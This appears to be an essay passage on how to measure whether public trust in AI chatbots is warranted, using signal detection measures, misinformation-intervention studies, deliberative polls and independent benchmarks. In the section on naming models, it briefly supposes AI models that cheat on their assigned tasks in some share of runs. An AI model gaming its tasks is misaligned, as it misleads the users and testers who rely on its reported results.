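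Using *d′* requires assuming that each chatbot gives a person some impression of how trustworthy it is, and that the person trusts any chatbot whose impression passes their cut-off. It also requires assuming that the impressions of good and bad chatbots form two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real products. If bad chatbots ranged from obviously poor to convincing while the good ones all seemed much alike, *d′* could change just because people had become more willing to trust.

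In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) call equal width a strong assumption and use ratings to avoid it. If people rate each chatbot from 1 to 7, researchers can calculate *H* and *F* six times, first counting only a 7 as trust, then a 6 or 7, and so on. They can then draw a curve through the results. Steyvers and colleagues used the area under that curve to measure discrimination.

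Pooling everyone's answers can also mislead. Suppose the trusting half of a public trusts 90% of good systems and 57% of bad ones, while the cautious half trusts 43% and 10%. Each half has a *d′* of about 1.1, but the averages, 66.5% and 33.5%, give only 0.85. Researchers therefore need each respondent to rate several good and several bad systems, which the Melbourne survey didn't ask of anyone. With only a few ratings each, many people will trust all the good systems or none of the bad ones, and z is infinite at 100% and at 0%. A statistical model that estimates everyone's discrimination together can handle these cases.

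### When one mistake matters more

The example has equal numbers of good and bad chatbots, which makes cautious people look more accurate than they would if most chatbots were good. With 50 good chatbots and 50 bad ones, public A makes 40 mistakes per 100 decisions and public B makes 30. With 95 good chatbots and five bad ones, public A makes 22 mistakes and public B makes 39, even though each public trusts good and bad chatbots at the same rates as before. The two do equally well when two-thirds of the chatbots are good. This is one reason why high trust in routine childhood vaccines, nearly all of which deserve it, is less worrying than equally high trust in a new market where some products deserve trust and others don't.

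Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A patient who refuses a good chatbot may have to ring a pharmacist, while one who trusts a bad chatbot may take a dangerous dose. In the market with 95 good systems, public B's caution would reduce total harm only if trusting a bad system were about ten times as harmful as refusing a good one. That ratio seems plausible for a chatbot that advises on doses, but not for one that suggests recipes.

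A pollster who combined unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust into one number would have to decide, for everybody, how much weight each mistake gets. No formula can supply these weights, since they depend on what people stand to lose.

### What researchers learned from fake news

Misinformation researchers have already argued over the difference between discernment and general doubt. The argument began with *Bad News*, a free browser game that over a million people have played. Players win followers by spreading misinformation, using tricks such as impersonation and conspiracy theories, which is meant to help them recognise those tricks elsewhere. Its creators compare it to a vaccine containing a weakened virus. In early studies, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before it, and researchers took this as a sign that the game worked.

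Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of these studies, covering *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19. Compared with people who played Tetris or did nothing, players became about 0.41 standard deviations more inclined to call any headline false. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by only 0.08 standard deviations more than the comparison group's, a difference that could easily be chance. The games had roughly the opposite effect to public A's campaign, making people less willing to believe headlines without much changing their judgement.

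*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these treatments lowered belief in false claims, true claims, or both. Only fact-checks in the United States clearly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, and one kind of news coverage made it worse in Poland. No treatment had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Most of the treatments left general trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions unchanged, so a survey that measured only general trust would have missed the changes in people's beliefs.

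Hoes and colleagues also argue that because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, a little extra doubt about everything may do more harm than good. People already seem to lean toward doubt. In 203 of the 303 results that Pfänder and Altay collected from earlier research, participants made more mistakes about true news than about false news, though usually only slightly more.

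The game's supporters have replied with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos of this kind improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford is mostly impressed, but points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, so pooling them would not remove any flaw they share. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, combined 30 experiments and reached the opposite conclusion, that both this training and media literacy lessons made people more suspicious without improving discrimination.

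The choice of headlines may explain some of the disagreement. In the first study of *Bad News*, the researchers had made up the fake headlines, while the true ones had been all over the news, so players hardly needed to judge them. In a later Indian study with 1,002 people, discrimination did improve after the game, but everyone saw one set of headlines before it and another set afterwards, and the second set may simply have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indians and swapped the sets for half of them, they found no improvement. (They found none among the people who saw the original order either, so the headlines may not be the whole story.)

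If the chatbots in a survey that warrant trust are famous and the ones that don't are obscure, people who trust familiar names will appear discerning. The list should therefore include well-known systems that don't warrant trust and little-known ones that do, and the survey should record separately whether each respondent has heard of each system.

### Testing knowledge and changing the evidence

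Even a careful list can't prove that trust is warranted, because people may be judging by something that only correlates with quality. Extra questions would help researchers find out what people's trust depends on.

The most direct measure is a test of what respondents know about a system's record. The survey could ask how many dose questions out of 100 a particular chatbot gets wrong, and compare the answers with the pharmacists' count. If people who know the record trust the good chatbot and distrust the bad one, while everyone else trusts both, ignorance of the record probably explains much of the unwarranted trust. General quizzes about how AI works, like the one Tully and colleagues used, can't establish this, because someone can understand neural networks without knowing which chatbot gets doses wrong.

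Testing whether respondents know a chatbot's error rate is unfair to people who sensibly rely on others. Someone who trusts the chatbot because a well-informed friend does would fail. The survey should therefore also ask who checks the chatbot, who pays the checkers, and whether the checkers have ever failed a chatbot. A respondent who can answer those questions has some grounds for trust even without knowing the error rate.

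People also rush through surveys. In the preprint's analysis of 30 experiments, paying people for right answers improved their discrimination without making them stricter, so at least some mistakes in studies like these come from not trying. Small payments for correct answers about the record would help distinguish people who don't know from people who didn't bother to think. But paid respondents would be more careful than they are in daily life, so it would be best to pay only a randomly chosen half of the sample.

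Someone can know a chatbot's error rate and still trust it because of its friendly voice. To catch this, researchers can borrow Jacovi's causal test and change the evidence instead of the system. One random group would read a genuine test report on a good chatbot, another a genuine report on a bad one, and two more an advertisement for each that contained no evidence. Made-up results might look like this:

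| Material | Trust in the good chatbot | Trust in the bad chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Test report | 58% | 35% |
| Advertisement | 57% | 57% |

Here people do respond to evidence, but the advertisement raises trust in the good chatbot almost as much as an excellent test result does, and it raises trust in the bad one by the same amount. A version closer to Batteux's experiment would give the same people a favourable report first and a less favourable one later. Because the reports are real, the researchers don't have to deceive participants about a product they might use.

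Such experiments may make people look more responsive than they are. Respondents who have just read a damning report can guess the purpose of the next question and may answer accordingly. The effects may also fade. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again after a week, all the effects had gone. A second interview some weeks later would show how much of the change had lasted.

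### Opinion after deliberation

Someone who reads one test report has still heard only one side. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, runs polls to find out what people would think after hearing several sides. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers survey a sample of the public and give them briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. They then retake the survey, while a control group takes both surveys without deliberating.

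*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) describes a poll about chatbots that the lab ran with Meta in October 2023, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and 1,108 people in control groups. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by four to nine points in every country. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots copy biases from their training data also rose, by more than 11 points. A single trust question could not have shown that participants had come to like AI better while also learning more about one of its faults.

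The results are weak evidence that informed people trust AI more. Meta, which makes chatbots, chose the four countries, although an advisory committee vetted the briefing material. Fewer than a tenth of the people the pollsters first interviewed took part, and weighting the results by age or education can't fully correct for who is willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. More participants had used a chatbot by the end (71% in the United States, up from 60%), so some may have changed their minds because of that experience rather than the arguments.

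Deliberation also cannot show that the later opinion is the right one, because participants judged AI in general and no benchmark exists for how much trust that deserves. The method would be more useful here if the groups discussed two particular systems, one that had passed independent testing and one that had failed. Discussion should then raise trust in the first system relative to the second. If it raised trust in both equally, it would have persuaded participants to trust AI without helping them tell the two systems apart.

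Participants seem able to draw such distinctions. In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but were more open to those if users had to approve each action. Six technology companies took part in the project, and Fishkin described it partly as "building trust", a different aim from finding out whether trust is deserved. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers another poll, from October 2025, on programs that make decisions about people in workplaces, healthcare and housing. People rarely choose these systems themselves, so their considered view of the safeguards may be more useful than their view of the products.

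### Norris's comparison of governments

The political scientist Pippa Norris has compared trust with an external benchmark, though for governments rather than AI. *Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022) uses surveys from about 80 societies between 2017 and 2021 to compare trust in government, parliament, parties and the civil service with expert ratings of how well each country was governed. It separates open societies, with free media, from closed ones.

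In the 43 open societies, people trusted their institutions more where experts rated governance higher, with a correlation of 0.56. In the 35 closed societies the correlation was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. Within this group, trust was higher in the less democratic countries. In *The Cultural Roots of Democratic Backsliding*, Norris calls people credulous if they overestimate how well an institution performs, cynical if they underestimate it, and skeptical if their judgement is reasonably accurate.

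Norris considers three explanations for the results in closed societies. Citizens there may want different things from a government, such as order before freedom. They may be afraid to tell an interviewer what they think, and experiments with indirect questions suggest that direct ones inflate support for leaders in repressive countries. Or they may believe what state media tell them. Norris thinks fear contributes but gives most weight to the supply of information, though the correlations can't show how much each explanation contributes. The benchmark has weaknesses too, since experts on a country and its newspaper readers may have formed their views from the same articles.

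She also found that people who thought their government was honest and democratic trusted it more, in closed societies as much as in open ones. A statistical model that combined these perceptions with people's finances and backgrounds explained 37% of the variation in trust in closed societies and 31% in open ones. So perceived trustworthiness can predict trust well even where trust has no connection with expert ratings of performance. For the same reason, the Melbourne team's model can't show that trust in AI is warranted, however well it predicts that trust.

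Norris's comparison also suggests a prediction about AI products. A chatbot whose maker publishes no error rates and lets nobody else test it resembles a closed society, because users hear mainly from the maker. If she is right about information, trust should follow quality more closely among products with independent, public test results than among products without them. Researchers could check this with a single survey covering both kinds of product.

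### Who decides which systems are good

Everything above depends on somebody's list of good and bad systems. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested idea, and that the people with the power to define it tend to shape it. It found that researchers focus mostly on technical qualities such as robustness, and less on social and ethical ones. A survey that relied only on technical tests would count an accurate AI system used in welfare as good even if claimants had no way to appeal, and would treat a claimant who distrusted it as mistaken.

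The benchmark also has to match the survey question. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* reports an international survey that asked people how far they trusted various parties to act in their best interest. Chatbots came second, just behind family doctors and ahead of faith leaders and elected representatives. Jackson notes that chatbots, unlike doctors, have no duty of care. Error rates can't show whether this kind of trust is warranted. Researchers would need to test whether a chatbot puts its user's interests first, for instance by checking whether it recommends products that its maker profits from.

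A survey about general AI systems has to name the model, not just its maker. Suppose an independent lab finds that one of a company's models cheats on its assigned tasks in 8% of runs and another in 60%. Researchers could not then tell whether a respondent's trust in "the company's AI" not to cheat is warranted.

Whether trust is warranted also depends on the standard chosen. If a good model is one that cheats in at most 5% of runs, people who trust the first model not to cheat are wrong, but if the limit is 10%, they are right. A model that never cheats may still fail in other ways, such as getting a dose wrong. Anyone who uses the results is also trusting the lab that designed and ran the tests, and a lab that sells security services may gain customers when AI looks dangerous.

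Auditors might see more of what goes on inside a company. But a company that hires its own auditor chooses who judges it, and until minimum standards are agreed, there is no settled definition of a good result. An audit of internal controls can establish whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is weaker evidence about what the company's chatbot tells a patient. The public will learn little from any audit unless the auditors publish their findings, including the failures.

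### Values, errors and capture

Many of the differences in what people want from AI are about how much risk to accept, so researchers can judge each respondent's trust by that person's own standard. The survey would first ask how many wrong doses in 100 the respondent would tolerate, before naming any product. If the chatbot gets three in 100 wrong, someone who would tolerate only one is misplacing her trust by her own standard, while a neighbour who would tolerate five is right to trust it. Some people object to AI for reasons unrelated to performance, such as its effect on jobs. A benchmark has no bearing on those objections, and the survey should simply report them.

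Experts make mistakes as well. In 2016 many of them would have put Dengvaxia on a list of good vaccines for nine-year-olds. Suppose testers put one in ten good systems on the bad list and one in ten bad systems on the good list. Public B's true rates of 60% and 20% would then appear to be 56% and 24%, and its *d′* would appear to be 0.86 instead of 1.09. Random errors in a benchmark make the public seem less discerning than it is. But if the same false report misleads both the experts and the public, credulous people seem more discerning than they are. Researchers can reduce these errors by leaving out systems on which the evidence is unclear, and by recalculating old results when a grade changes.

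Capture is the hardest objection to answer. If a company got its product onto the list of trustworthy systems by persuading or paying the people who compile it, the survey would count all false trust in that product as warranted. The best protection is evidence the company doesn't control, such as insurance claims in Waymo's case. For a dosing chatbot, pharmacists could pose as patients without telling the company, much as inspectors posed as members of the public to test the police. A second body could also retest a random tenth of the systems. Researchers should calculate the results with two benchmarks from organisations with different funders. If public A looks more discerning than public B with one benchmark but less discerning with the other, they should report that they can't tell which public is more discerning.

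These answers are much stronger for a narrow task, such as advice on doses, than for AI as a whole, so a survey would do best to start with a few tasks where the evidence is good.

### Safeguards against gaming

The organisations whose systems appear in the survey should not run it, pay for it directly, or choose the testers. Gavi created a similar conflict of interest when it let the governments it paid count the vaccinated children. The pollster and the testers should also be separate from each other, because a body that did both jobs could pick systems that made the public's trust look warranted or unwarranted.

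Publishing *H* and *F* together makes it harder to pass off a general shift in trust as better judgement. A campaign that praises all AI raises both rates, and one that frightens people about all AI lowers both, as the *Bad News* game may have done with headlines. Either campaign could be presented as progress by publishing only the rate that improved. Better judgement raises *H* or lowers *F* without a matching change in the other.

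The list of systems has to change between rounds, and nobody outside the research team should know it in advance. Otherwise, companies could advertise the chatbots on the list, and a government could coach the public on the ten names. But a changing list makes rounds harder to compare. For example, if regulators forced the worst chatbots off the market, the remaining ones would be harder to tell apart, and *d′* would fall even though everyone was safer. Researchers can allow for this by repeating some systems between rounds, swapping the rest at random between groups of respondents, and publishing how far apart the good and bad systems were on the benchmark.

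Finally, nobody's budget, bonus or training signal should depend on the level of trust. Rewarding *d′*, which measures how well people distinguish reliable from unreliable AI answers, would be less harmful, but officials would still find it easier to teach people the survey answers than to improve their judgement. A government that wants to pay for better chatbots could pay companies for reducing the number of wrong doses, provided that pharmacists the companies don't employ count them.
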